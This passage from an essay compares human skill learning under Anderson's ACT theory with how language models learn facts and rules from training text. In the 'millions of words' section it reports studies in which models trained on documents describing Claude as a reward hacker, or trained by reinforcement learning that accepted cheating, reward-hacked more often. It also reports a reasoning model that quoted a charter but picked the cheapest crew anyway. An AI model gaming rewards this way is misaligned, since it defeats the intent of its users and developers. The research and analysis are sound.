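Here *s* is +1 if the description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for a refusal, so a positive effect means that the model moved in the described direction. The average effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), so the description did influence the model, but the model still refused almost every time. An effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The paper equates this with a rise from a 1% to a 3% chance of giving advice, but by its own formula the chance rises from 1% to about 1.8%.

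Another of their tasks had larger effects. The examples were short profiles of teachers, in which 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Descriptions then claimed the opposite about a country missing from the profiles. The effect was 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 and 0.52 in the largest, which has more than 400 times as many weights. In Llama-2 7B it was 1.46. If the examples alone gave a 20% chance that an Italian teacher was a woman, an effect of 0.52 would raise it to about 30%, and 1.46 to about 52%. A model that answered according to the description would be at about 90%.

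Matching words can't fully explain this. The effects were smaller but still present when the descriptions named a country's large cities instead of the country, and most remained when the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female". The models had learned some of the meaning, but the pattern in the examples usually had more influence. This fits the theory's prediction that a practised habit can override a rule the learner has only been told.

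### Millions of words about one behaviour

GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models are now several generations old, and later studies used much more text. Developers are interested in this work because they can't demonstrate every behaviour they want from a model. They hope documents describing how it should behave will cover the situations the examples miss.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports a preliminary study at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of a request, for instance by exaggerating a phone's features in a review. One set of documents, about 150 million tokens long, claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, always does this when it can. Another claimed that it never does. In the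 largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. One of the smaller models showed no increase.

In these tests, the models could write private notes before acting, so they could recall the documents openly. In the largest model, the share of cases with notes about how to get the most reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. But the researchers also tested, without any notes, whether models flatter a user's political views. The documents still had an effect after some kinds of further training, but none after supervised training on example conversations.

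More realistic further training removed most of the harmful effects. A follow-up by Hu and colleagues resembles the search for the German bonus. They took models that hardly ever reasoned about reward and put them through reinforcement learning that accepted both cheating and honest solutions. All of the models learned to cheat more. Those trained earlier on documents saying that Claude is a reward hacker reasoned about reward much more often afterwards, although the documents had shown almost no effect before the reinforcement learning.

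Documents can also affect what a model learns from its examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were trained on beforehand.

The most demanding tests so far are less encouraging. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 110 billion weights on an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. The charter requires, for example, that a crew have any special skill the voyage needs, and that the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year go first. The models read up to a billion tokens of text that featured the charter, and then trained on example assignments. In one experiment, those examples required applying only five of the charter's seven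 clauses.

The models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, and so did control models that had never read the charter. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the score from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Some of this gain came from examples inside the documents. When the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated the two clauses with ones that only described them, the gain shrank "by a factor of 0.73" in the larger model and 0.35 in the smaller. These factors could be the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained, but either way some of the gain came from description alone.

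They also invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with a double semicolon and a truth value can be "Perhaps". After reading about it, the models practised on examples that used four of its unusual rules. They got better at following those rules and worse at following four others that the examples left out. The examples did not contradict the missing rules, but a model may learn not to use a rule by practising on code that never uses it.

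In a further experiment, all 8,192 example assignments fitted two motives equally well: following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew. When the researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air on cases where the motives led to different choices, it chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. They repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the cheapest crew was chosen over the charter's, and the rate fell to 13%. The charter's influence was less fragile than the 2% suggests, because the other examples fitted either motive and only these 164 showed the model which one to follow. Still, the 164 examples affected its choices more than 190 million tokens of reading did, and the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

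Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* for the finding that the effects of such documents tend to disappear once developers train a model to reason. Their own reasoning model, a version of Gemma 4, kept some of the effect. It sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its written reasoning, though it had seen them only in the documents, used them to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest one. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them. Asking it which crew the charter required in the same case would have helped them find out.

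## Repetition, varied wording and questions as practice

GPT-3 learned almost nothing it could act on from hundreds of identical descriptions of a chatbot, while hundreds of paraphrases had some effect. The number of repetitions is therefore a poor measure of how much practice a model has had. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with a simpler task, answering questions about facts. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere.

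### One biography or five

Each biography had six sentences, which normally gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. After reading the biographies hundreds of times, the models could predict the first word or word fragment of each fact more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as where Anya Briar Forger was born, and tested them on the other half. The results depended on the form of the biographies:

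| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the usual order | 9.7 |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the usual order | 41 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6 |

Birth dates account for 5.5 of the 9.7 percentage points. The models gave the right birth date a third of the time, and it always came straight after the name. More repetition did not help. A model more than five times as large also failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

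Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings the same for all five rows, so the better models did not train for longer. Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording, but only when the model saw the same person's facts in several orders.

### What the model ties a fact to

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier almost always identified the employer at the word just before it, but hardly ever at earlier points. The model had linked Anya Forger's employer, Meta, to all the text before it, including her birth date, Princeton and MIT. A question contains her name but none of that text, so the model had no cue for the answer. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers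 identified all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the name alone, which succeeded for the same models that answered questions well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because predicting a fact from a name is nearly the same task as answering a question about that fact. The sudden jump just before the employer is harder to explain another way.

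In Anderson's terms, a biography that a model has memorised in one wording looks more like a production than a fact. The production's condition is a particular run of text, its action is the next word, and it works only in the practised direction. Varying the wording turns the biography into something the model can retrieve for another purpose, as a person can with a fact. People learn in the opposite order, starting with the fact and turning it into a habit through repetition.

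### Questions as lessons in retrieval

Allen-Zhu and Li also got good results when they mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for afterwards. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, although it had read only one biography of each person. It first learned the answers to the practice questions, then connected them to the biographies of the same people, and only later could answer questions about the people it had no practice questions for. The researchers compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers.

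Practice with facts about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Its accuracy on questions about people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

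In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning facts from learning how to retrieve them by training in two stages. They used two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and facts about the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other was also trained on them in four more forms, including a question and a command. Both copies were then trained on 1,000 new facts, all as statements, and could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got none right, and the other got 97.7% right. The first copy still got none right after four times as much training on the new statements.

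The early practice helped even when its answers were wrong. When the researchers paired each country with another country's capital, the model later retrieved 68.1% of the new facts, averaged over two forms of request. It retrieved 94.4% after practice with currencies and 1.2% after practice with statements alone.

However, the skill that carried over was narrow. The successful test prompt differs only by a dash from "Capital of A:", one of the forms in the early training. On "X's capital is", which had less in common with the practised forms, accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. A person who knows a capital can name it however the request is punctuated.

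The fact was still in the model when the request failed. Jang and colleagues copied the internal activity just before the answer from successful requests into failing ones, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. This is stronger evidence than a classifier provides, because it changed what the model did. It also suggests a different fault from the one in the biographies. In the short sentences about capitals, the country's name was always close to the answer, so the model probably linked the fact to the name easily, but it lacked a way to get from an unfamiliar request to the fact.

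Anderson's novice already has general procedures for finding and applying a fact. These small models had to learn such procedures, and they could learn them from unrelated or even false examples.

### Repetition without speed

When people practise, they get faster along a characteristic curve, the power law of practice:

*T* = *T*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *T*₁ is the time the first attempt takes, *T* is the time the *n*th attempt takes, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1. If *b* is 0.5 and the first attempt takes 10 seconds, the fourth takes 5 seconds and the hundredth takes 1 second. The improvement never quite stops, but each further gain takes more practice. Anderson explained the curve partly by productions growing stronger with use. He also estimated that anyone needs at least 100 hours to become reasonably proficient at a significant cognitive skill.

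A model has no direct counterpart to this speed-up. It uses about the same computation per token whether a fact appeared in training once or a thousand times, so it can finish sooner only by writing less. Repetition changes the probability of the right answer, so the closest equivalent of a practice curve plots accuracy against the number of times the fact appeared in training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures learning this way. A single moment of learning would be hard to define, because a model can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

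*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that each time a model encounters a fact in training, the fact's probability rises a little, then falls part of the way back as the model trains on other text. Knowledge builds up from the gains that remain. In the 7-billion-weight model OLMo, exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the test.

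Repetition can also do harm. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved for about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply because of overfitting, in which the model fits the exact wording and does worse on everything else. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a limit of 64 repetitions in its experiments. The power law includes no such decline. The closest human parallel is the Einstellung effect, but people who show it do not get worse at the method they practised.

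### Varied examples

People also learn more from varied examples. The psychologists Gick and Holyoak tested whether a story about a fortress would help people solve a problem about treating a tumour. They later found that people applied the story's idea to the problem more readily after comparing two different stories that shared it. The equivalent for a model is varied text about the same fact.

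O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this on Qwen3 models with invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a model on either one statement of the fact in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact. They then asked, for example, whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, while a lenient score also accepted answers that stated the fact but failed to use it.

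Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient measure than on the strict one, so they often stated the fact without drawing the right conclusion. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

In a further test, O'Neill and colleagues used 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact, with no worked applications. The difference still shrank, from 27.4 points to 5.4. This counts against the simple idea that a model fails to use a fact it can state because it has never practised using that fact. Once the model could retrieve the fact flexibly, it seems to have applied it using abilities it already had. But deciding what a metal will do in liquid nitrogen takes only a step or two.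 A rule that calls for an unfamiliar procedure might still need worked examples.

The benefit of rewording also has limits. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, nine paraphrases let performance keep improving for about 40 exposures in models with at least 7 billion weights, but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. On questions that required inference, the original wording worked nearly as well as the paraphrases when each weight update used a batch of 256 texts. Larger batches probably mix in more general text, which also prevents overfitting. Varied wording may therefore help partly by preventing the harm that repetition causes.

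The number of rewordings a model needs varies. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which describes a method of further training a model on facts about companies, found that gains levelled off after about three paraphrases. The chatbot experiment used 300, but its models were older and had to act on a description.

A person may need only one reading, but the comparison favors people because an adult who reads a biography already knows the language, knows what a birth city is, and has spent decades answering questions about what they have read. Allen-Zhu and Li's models began with none of this. A model can also use a fact after one reading if the fact stays in its context. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the original model scored 91% on the lenient measure when the prompt contained the fact. This resembles a person answering with the page open, whereas the rewordings are meant to store the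 fact in the weights.

### Spreading practice out

*The right time to learn* (2016), a review of research on learning, reports that people remember more when they spread their practice over time than when they do it all at once. This spacing effect holds for facts, concepts and motor skills. In ACT-R, each encounter with a fact adds to its activation, which determines how easily a person can retrieve it, and each addition decays over time. According to *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026), the standard activation equation fits long-term learning and forgetting but does not reproduce the spacing effect. Pavlik and Anderson corrected this in 2005 by making an addition decay faster if the fact's activation was still high when the person encountered it again.

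Spacing must mean something different for a model, because its weights do not decay with time. A model forgets when it is trained on something else, so the gap between two repetitions consists of other training. Some methods measure this gap in training steps instead of days, but *FOREVER* (2026) objects that the same number of steps can leave a model in quite different states.

Spacing out repetitions may still help somewhat. Training changes the weights more when the model predicts a text badly, so a repetition should teach the model less while the fact is fresh than after the model has begun to forget it.

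In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) tried a schedule from flashcard software while training models on new Wikipedia text. If a model predicts an example fairly well each time, the gap between reviews of that example grows from 1 training step to 6, 15 and 38. If the model predicts it badly, the gap goes back to 1. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on older material was 50.2% before the new training. It was 43% after training on new text alone, 46.2% with old examples mixed in at random, and 51.6% with the schedule.

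The schedule helped the smaller TinyLlama much more, raising its score from 25.2% with random review to 49%, but those scores are hard to trust. The questions are multiple-choice in the style of MMLU, a benchmark with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the model trained on new text alone scored 11.7%. It may have lost the ability to answer in the required form, in which case the schedule helped partly by preserving that ability. Raising the share of old examples from 20% to 35% also cut the schedule's score on old material from 49.6% to 23.4%, a surprisingly large drop for such a change.

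The schedule also repeats difficult examples more often than easy ones. To isolate the effect of spacing, researchers would have to repeat every example the same number of times, leave the same amount of other training between the last repetition and the test, and vary only the gaps between repetitions. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), which simulated a memory store separate from a model's weights, widely spaced facts had a retention rate of 99.4% and bunched ones 23%. The paper acknowledges that the spaced facts may have done better simply because their last repetition was more recent.

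Retention also depends on what the model learns during the gap. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered about 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later facts came with varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. In this experiment, retention of the first fact depended on how the model practised the later ones, and how it had practised the first fact made no clear difference. Standard accounts of spacing concentrate on practice of the fact itself.

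### Being tested

Trying to recall something also strengthens memory. The psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either reread a passage or write down what they could remember of it, without anyone correcting their answers. The students who reread it did better five minutes later, but those who had tried to recall it did better after a week. A model gains nothing from such an attempt unless someone trains it on the result.

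Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *TELLME*, apply the idea to financial and medical texts by adding questions and answers to each training text. In finance, their model scored 38.8%, and a model that had only read the texts scored 37.4%. A third model, which read the texts first and trained on the questions afterwards, fell from 33.1% before training to 31.4%. The improvement of up to 23.6% that they report in finance is relative to this third model. In medicine, their method raised the average score of the four models they tested by only 0.09 points over the untrained models.

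This training also does not involve recall. The answers are part of the text, so the model learns to predict them without first producing its own. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that the accompanying text did not answer, so the answers gave the model extra information.

O'Neill and colleagues came closer to a real test. They used one copy of a model as a teacher, with the new fact in its prompt, and another copy as a student, without the fact. In one version, the student learned from answers the teacher had written. In another, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. After training on twenty facts, the student that wrote its own answers got 27% or 31% of questions about the earlier facts right, depending on how the researchers measured its distance from the teacher. The student that learned from the teacher's answers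 got 13%.

This looks like a testing effect, but variety could explain the advantage, because the student wrote a new answer at every step while the teacher's answers stayed the same. Ordinary training on the prepared varied examples did better than either, at 46%.

Even a student model that writes its own answers gets narrower practice than a person does. A geometry student who chooses the wrong postulate gets stuck a few lines later and has to find the mistake. When a model learns by predicting a text, each prediction starts from the correct preceding words, whatever the model predicted before. Unlike in reinforcement learning, it never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors.

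## Do models keep facts apart from habits?

ACT stores facts and productions separately, and one difference between them is direction. Someone who knows that Lima is the capital of Peru can name either one when given the other, while a production runs only from its condition to its action. Facts in ACT also do not directly control behaviour, so a person can remember a claim after deciding that it is false. A language model that learns by predicting text always works forwards, from the words so far to the next one. If training gives it facts in ACT's sense, it should be able to use them in both directions and disregard the ones it has reason to doubt.

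### A rule practised one way

In 1994, Anderson and Fincham had people memorise eight facts about sports schedules, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They then explained that each fact illustrated a rule. The second skydiving session always comes two days after the first and one hour earlier in the day, so if the first is on Friday at 3, the second is on Sunday at 2. For half of the sports, people always worked out the second session from the first, and for the other half they always worked out the first from the second. After 40 or more trials with a rule, they were faster and more accurate in the direction they had practised.

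Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, tracked how this difference develops. Their 28 students practised each of eight such rules in one direction, 16 times a day for four days. Each day, the students also began to use two more of the rules in reverse. On the last day, they were 0.39 seconds slower in reverse on the rules they had first reversed on the third or fourth day, but about equally fast both ways on those they had first reversed on the first or second day. In a second experiment, with twice as many trials a day and a fifth day of practice, the delay on the rules reversed later was 0.60 seconds.

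Anderson and colleagues explain the delay by compilation. A student soon works out the rule as a fact, namely that the second session is two days later and one hour earlier than the first. General routines can apply this fact forwards by adding two days or backwards by subtracting them, and neither direction is harder. With practice, the student forms a production for skydiving that works in only one direction. In the other direction, the student still has to use the stated rule, which gives the answer more slowly. This account fits the students' reports that they were already using a rule on most trials on the first day, before any asymmetry had appeared.

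Kessler (1988) found a similar pattern in people learning the programming language LISP. They practised either working out what a line of code produces or writing code for a given result, and were better at the task they had practised than at the other. Pennington and colleagues (1995) also found this difference, but with some transfer from one task to the other.

A memorised example behaves differently from a practised rule. Rabinowitz and Goldberg (1995) had people do sums with letters, such as D + 3 = G, where the answer is the letter three places after D. People who practised only a few of these sums were also quick at the reverse, G − 3, apparently because they had memorised the whole sum and could recall it in either direction. In the second sports experiment, the asymmetry should therefore have been weaker for examples that came up repeatedly, but the researchers found no significant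 difference. They suspect that the students often used the rule even when they could have remembered the answer.

### The reversal curse

A sentence in a model's training text is much more like a memorised example than a practised rule, so the human evidence suggests that the model should be able to recall either part of the sentence when given the other. But Berglund and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on sentences such as "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce the name when given the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called".

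Berglund and others examined this failure in a separate paper, *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 on invented facts in many wordings, and for one set of facts every wording put the description before the name. The model then gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability after the description than a random name, so the probabilities showed no sign that it had even partly learned those facts in reverse.

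The effect also appeared in facts that a model had learned in ordinary training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given only her name. Text about the family presumably names the son first far more often than the mother.

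If a model's predictions all came from one consistent set of beliefs, this could not happen. By Bayes's rule,

*P*(name | description) = *P*(description | name) × *P*(name) / *P*(description)

Before training, the model treats the description of Icardsville's mayor as unlikely after almost any name. Training makes the description likely after one particular name only, so the model should now strongly predict that name when given the description. But training adjusts only the prediction from name to description, and nothing forces the prediction from description to name to be consistent with it.

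What a model learns from a sentence looks like a habit by the test of direction, but the asymmetry is unusually large by human standards. The students were about half a second slower in the unpractised direction because they could fall back on the rule. The model failed almost completely, as if it had the production and no fact behind it. The nearest human case is the rare caller who can dial a number but no longer say it. A failure in one direction does not prove that someone has compiled a skill, though, because some human memories are also easier to recall in one direction. Most adults can state the order of the alphabet but find it hard to recite backwards.

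Allen-Zhu and Li report the same failure in a companion paper to their study of invented biographies. Their models could almost never name a person from facts about that person unless the training text had put the facts before the name. They trained these models from scratch, so the failure is unlikely to come from fine-tuning a finished model.

*The Reversal Curse* notes that a model can use the same sentence in both directions when it is in the context. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, found in controlled comparisons that models generally draw more flexible conclusions from information in the context than from the same information in fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the whole sentence is already there when the model starts to answer, so it can find the description and look back to the name, as a person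 can with a written note.

Most remedies give the model practice in the missing direction. Berglund and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of items in the training text, much as developers train image software on mirror images. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from facts in its context, including reversals, and added these to the training text. The model then performed better without the facts in its context, like a learner who thinks through what a new fact implies and then memorises the results. They also report that fine-tuning sometimes did produce reversals, when the reversed facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. The reversal curse is therefore not a fixed property of weights, but a model trained on one isolated sentence shouldn't be expected to reverse it.

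### Remembering a claim without acting on it

A false claim does the gullible child little harm if it is stored as a fact, because the child can disregard it, but if it is stored as a production, it immediately controls what the child does. Anderson compared adding a production to adding a line to a computer program, which can break a program that used to work. A programmer can delete the line, but an animal might die from the mistake.

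Earlier versions of ACT could turn any piece of knowledge into a production in one step, without practice. Critics objected that people cannot do this, and Anderson came to agree. If people could, someone who had just memorised a list of letters could give each letter its own production, and would recognise a letter from a long list as quickly as one from a short list.

Fine-tuning on text is more like the mechanism Anderson abandoned than the one that replaced it. Each batch of sentences changes the weights directly, and no separate process first checks whether the claims are true. The model could still learn to give some claims less influence if the text contains signs that they are unreliable.

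Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which source to believe. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, and these agreed with one of the two. The researchers varied how often they agreed with TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do:

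| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews (%) | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

In the last row, neither source was more reliable, so a model without a preference would score about 50%. In the other rows, the model nearly always recalled the version from the better source, even when that source was wrong about a quarter of the chatbots with extra evidence.

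This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The model may only have learned that a description without a source usually repeats what TechNews said, and it could learn that without treating BusinessNews as wrong. It also only had to state the chatbot's task, not perform it. Anderson's argument is about behaviour. Berglund and colleagues ran some early trials that would have tested it, in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, but they call the results inconclusive.

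Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model uses what it has marked as reliable. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024), they trained models on definitions of made-up names and on questions that depended on those definitions. One random string marked the definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked those that did not. The models then read new definitions with the same marks, and relied more on those marked reliable when answering questions.

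A mark of this kind affects how much the model learns from a text. Anderson's child instead takes in the whole claim, finds out later that it is false, and marks it then. To do the same, a model would have to find a claim it had already learned and stop it from influencing answers, while still being able to report what the claim was.

The position of the warning probably matters too. If a text says "according to BusinessNews" before a claim, the model learns to predict the claim after those words. If the text makes the claim first and calls it false in the next sentence, the model is trained to predict the claim with no warning before it. A person can apply the correction to what came before, and so can the model while the text is in its context, but training still rewards the model for predicting the false sentence. How much of the false claim the model retains would depend on how often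 the claim appears in training and on what else the model has learned.

Existing knowledge seems to offer some protection against false claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) trained models on documents that presented false claims as true. The models often came to treat the claims much like their real knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic facts were brittle. This is somewhat like the child who spots a contradiction. But existing knowledge doesn't protect the child or the model in this way when a false claim conflicts with little else, such as a wrong date for an obscure event.

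### Where training puts facts and skills

Some of the best evidence that people store facts and habits separately comes from patients with brain damage. Patients with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text while remembering nothing of the practice. Patients with damage to the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, can remember their training on a classification task but fail to learn the task, which healthy people pick up as a habit.

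Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, looked for a comparable division in language models. They compared three groups of weights that occur in every layer of a standard model:

- *Query-key weights* determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point.
- *Value-output weights* determine what information it takes from those words. Together with the query-key weights, they make up the attention mechanism.
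- *Feed-forward weights* process the information at each position separately. Earlier research had linked them to stored facts.

The researchers first trained a small model with 25 million weights on two tasks. One was to memorise sequences of 64 random symbols, which the model can predict only by remembering them. The other was to explore a network of 32 points breadth-first, which means visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving further away. The researchers tested the model on networks it had not seen, so it needed a procedure rather than memory. It got 93.25% of these networks completely right.

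They then trained one group of weights at a time on something new. The new procedure was depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. The model reached about 91.2% accuracy when they trained only the query-key or only the value-output weights, and 90.5% when they trained only the feed-forward weights. The feed-forward group is nearly four times as large, and accuracy was about 86% when they trained only a part of it that matched the others in size. The order was reversed for new random sequences, with the feed-forward weights storing 2.8 bits per trained weight, the value-output weights 2.3 and the query-key weights 1.54.

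Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, the term psychologists use for the pattern seen in the two groups of patients. The dissociation in the model is much weaker. The patients largely lost one ability and kept the other, while every group of weights could learn both tasks, and some of the differences are small. The result shows that some parts of the model are better suited to one kind of learning.

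The effect on older knowledge was more surprising, because changing the value-output weights did more damage than changing the feed-forward weights, which store more. After learning depth-first search, the model kept 54% of its memorised sequences if only the query-key weights had changed, 28% if only the feed-forward weights had, and 19% if only the value-output weights had.

The researchers erased one group of weights in a trained model, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The model could not relearn sequences it never saw again, so any it recovered must have survived in the weights that were not erased. When the number of sequences was small, the model recovered about 42% of the information after losing its query-key weights, 35% after losing its value-output weights and almost none after losing its feed-forward weights. The feed-forward weights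 seem to hold most of what the model memorised, and the attention weights seem to provide access to it.

A further test supports this distinction between storage and access. When the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search, the model with changed value-output weights kept 75.5% of its memories instead of 19%. Those few sequences must have preserved or restored access to information the model still stored, because they cannot have restored the content of all the others. Jang and colleagues' models had a similar access problem: they failed to name capitals they had learned because they could not retrieve the fact from an unfamiliar request.

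The researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from 2024. As a skill, it learned to predict the output of short computer programs, and as facts, it learned the answers to 15,000 quiz questions. The figures are percentages:

| Weights trained | Program outputs predicted correctly | Earlier factual answers kept after learning this skill | New quiz answers recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
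| Query-key | 29.4 | 67.2 | 1.0 |
| Value-output | 29.2 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| Feed-forward | 21.1 | 6.8 | 92.2 |

The division between skills and facts is sharper in this model. The query-key weights learned the skill as well as any other group of weights and stored almost no new facts. But when the researchers trained all the weights together, as developers often do, the model kept only 4.6% of its earlier factual answers. Learning a skill this way made most of the tested facts unavailable, whereas a new production in ACT leaves the facts untouched.

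Learning facts through the feed-forward weights left most of the model's skills in place. However, it weakened one skill the researchers had also trained, which was answering from a passage in the context even when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. They suggest that the new facts compete with the passage. If so, the model's trained knowledge was influencing answers that it should not have affected, as a strong production would, although Anderson thought facts should not behave this way.

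The study's use of "declarative" also needs care. Peng and colleagues measured memory for a sequence by giving the model the correct beginning and checking how well it predicted what followed. They never asked it to recall the sequence backwards, so by the test of direction, the memory could just as well be a habit. The model also learned the procedures from examples alone, without being given a rule. The study therefore shows where arbitrary content and general procedures tend to end up, but not how a stated rule becomes a skill.

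### One set of weights under two names

Designers of software agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, also divide memory into the types used to describe human memory. They disagree about which type the model's weights are. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) classifies the weights as implicit procedural memory and the agent's code as explicit procedural memory. It places facts in a separate semantic memory, such as a database the agent can search, and records of past events in an episodic memory.

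*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* treats the weights as a memory for facts and separate skill files as procedural memory. It repeatedly cites Sumers and colleagues for the psychology behind this scheme but does not mention that they classify the weights differently. Its introduction also describes fine-tuning as a way to write procedural knowledge into the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the scheme. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) follows Sumers and colleagues and objects that procedural memory has had little explicit treatment, because it remains mostly implicit in the weights or scattered across prompts and scripts.

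The two schemes answer different questions. The survey's authors want to know what an agent's developer can add or revise without retraining, and a skill in a file is easy to replace. Sumers and colleagues start from how a model produces text. A classic production system rewrites strings of symbols by rules. They point out that a language model does something similar when it continues a prompt *X* with a text *Y*:

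*X* → *X Y*

A model differs from a traditional production in that it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations instead of specifying one. On this view, reciting a fact is a production like any other. This fits the reversal curse well, because a rule that leads from a name to a description doesn't provide a way to get from the description to the name.

Sumers and colleagues also share Anderson's caution about procedures. They consider writing to an agent's procedural memory much riskier than writing to its other memories, because a change there can introduce faults or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Their example of a safer kind of learning is Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts and writes down conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which it reads in its context on later attempts. If a note is wrong, the agent or its developer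 can mark it as false or delete it, as Anderson wanted for facts. Sumers and colleagues add that few researchers have studied how agents should modify or delete what they have stored.

A note in the context fits the term "declarative" better than anything in the weights does, because the model can use the note in both directions and a later note can correct it. But calling everything in the weights procedural would be too simple. With the same weights, a model may be able to name Lima from Peru and Peru from Lima, because people write about the pair in both orders, but be unable to name the mayor of Icardsville.

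## Training a model to leave out the written steps

A model that had compiled a rule would not need a note in its context or written steps to follow it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a model to multiply without writing out the steps. They first taught it long multiplication with every step written out, then deleted the steps from the training text a few at a time.

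### From full working to a bare answer

To multiply 12 by 34, the model first wrote the partial products, 48 and 360, and then their sum, 408. It wrote all numbers backwards, with the units first, because this made the digits easier to predict. The problem therefore read 2 1 × 4 3, and the answer 8 0 4. Deng and colleagues deleted the steps from the left:

| Tokens deleted | Steps the model writes | Answer |
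|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Let *x* be the problem, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ the tokens of the working, and *y* the answer. After *s* deletions, training minimises

−log *P*(*z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ, *y* | *x*)

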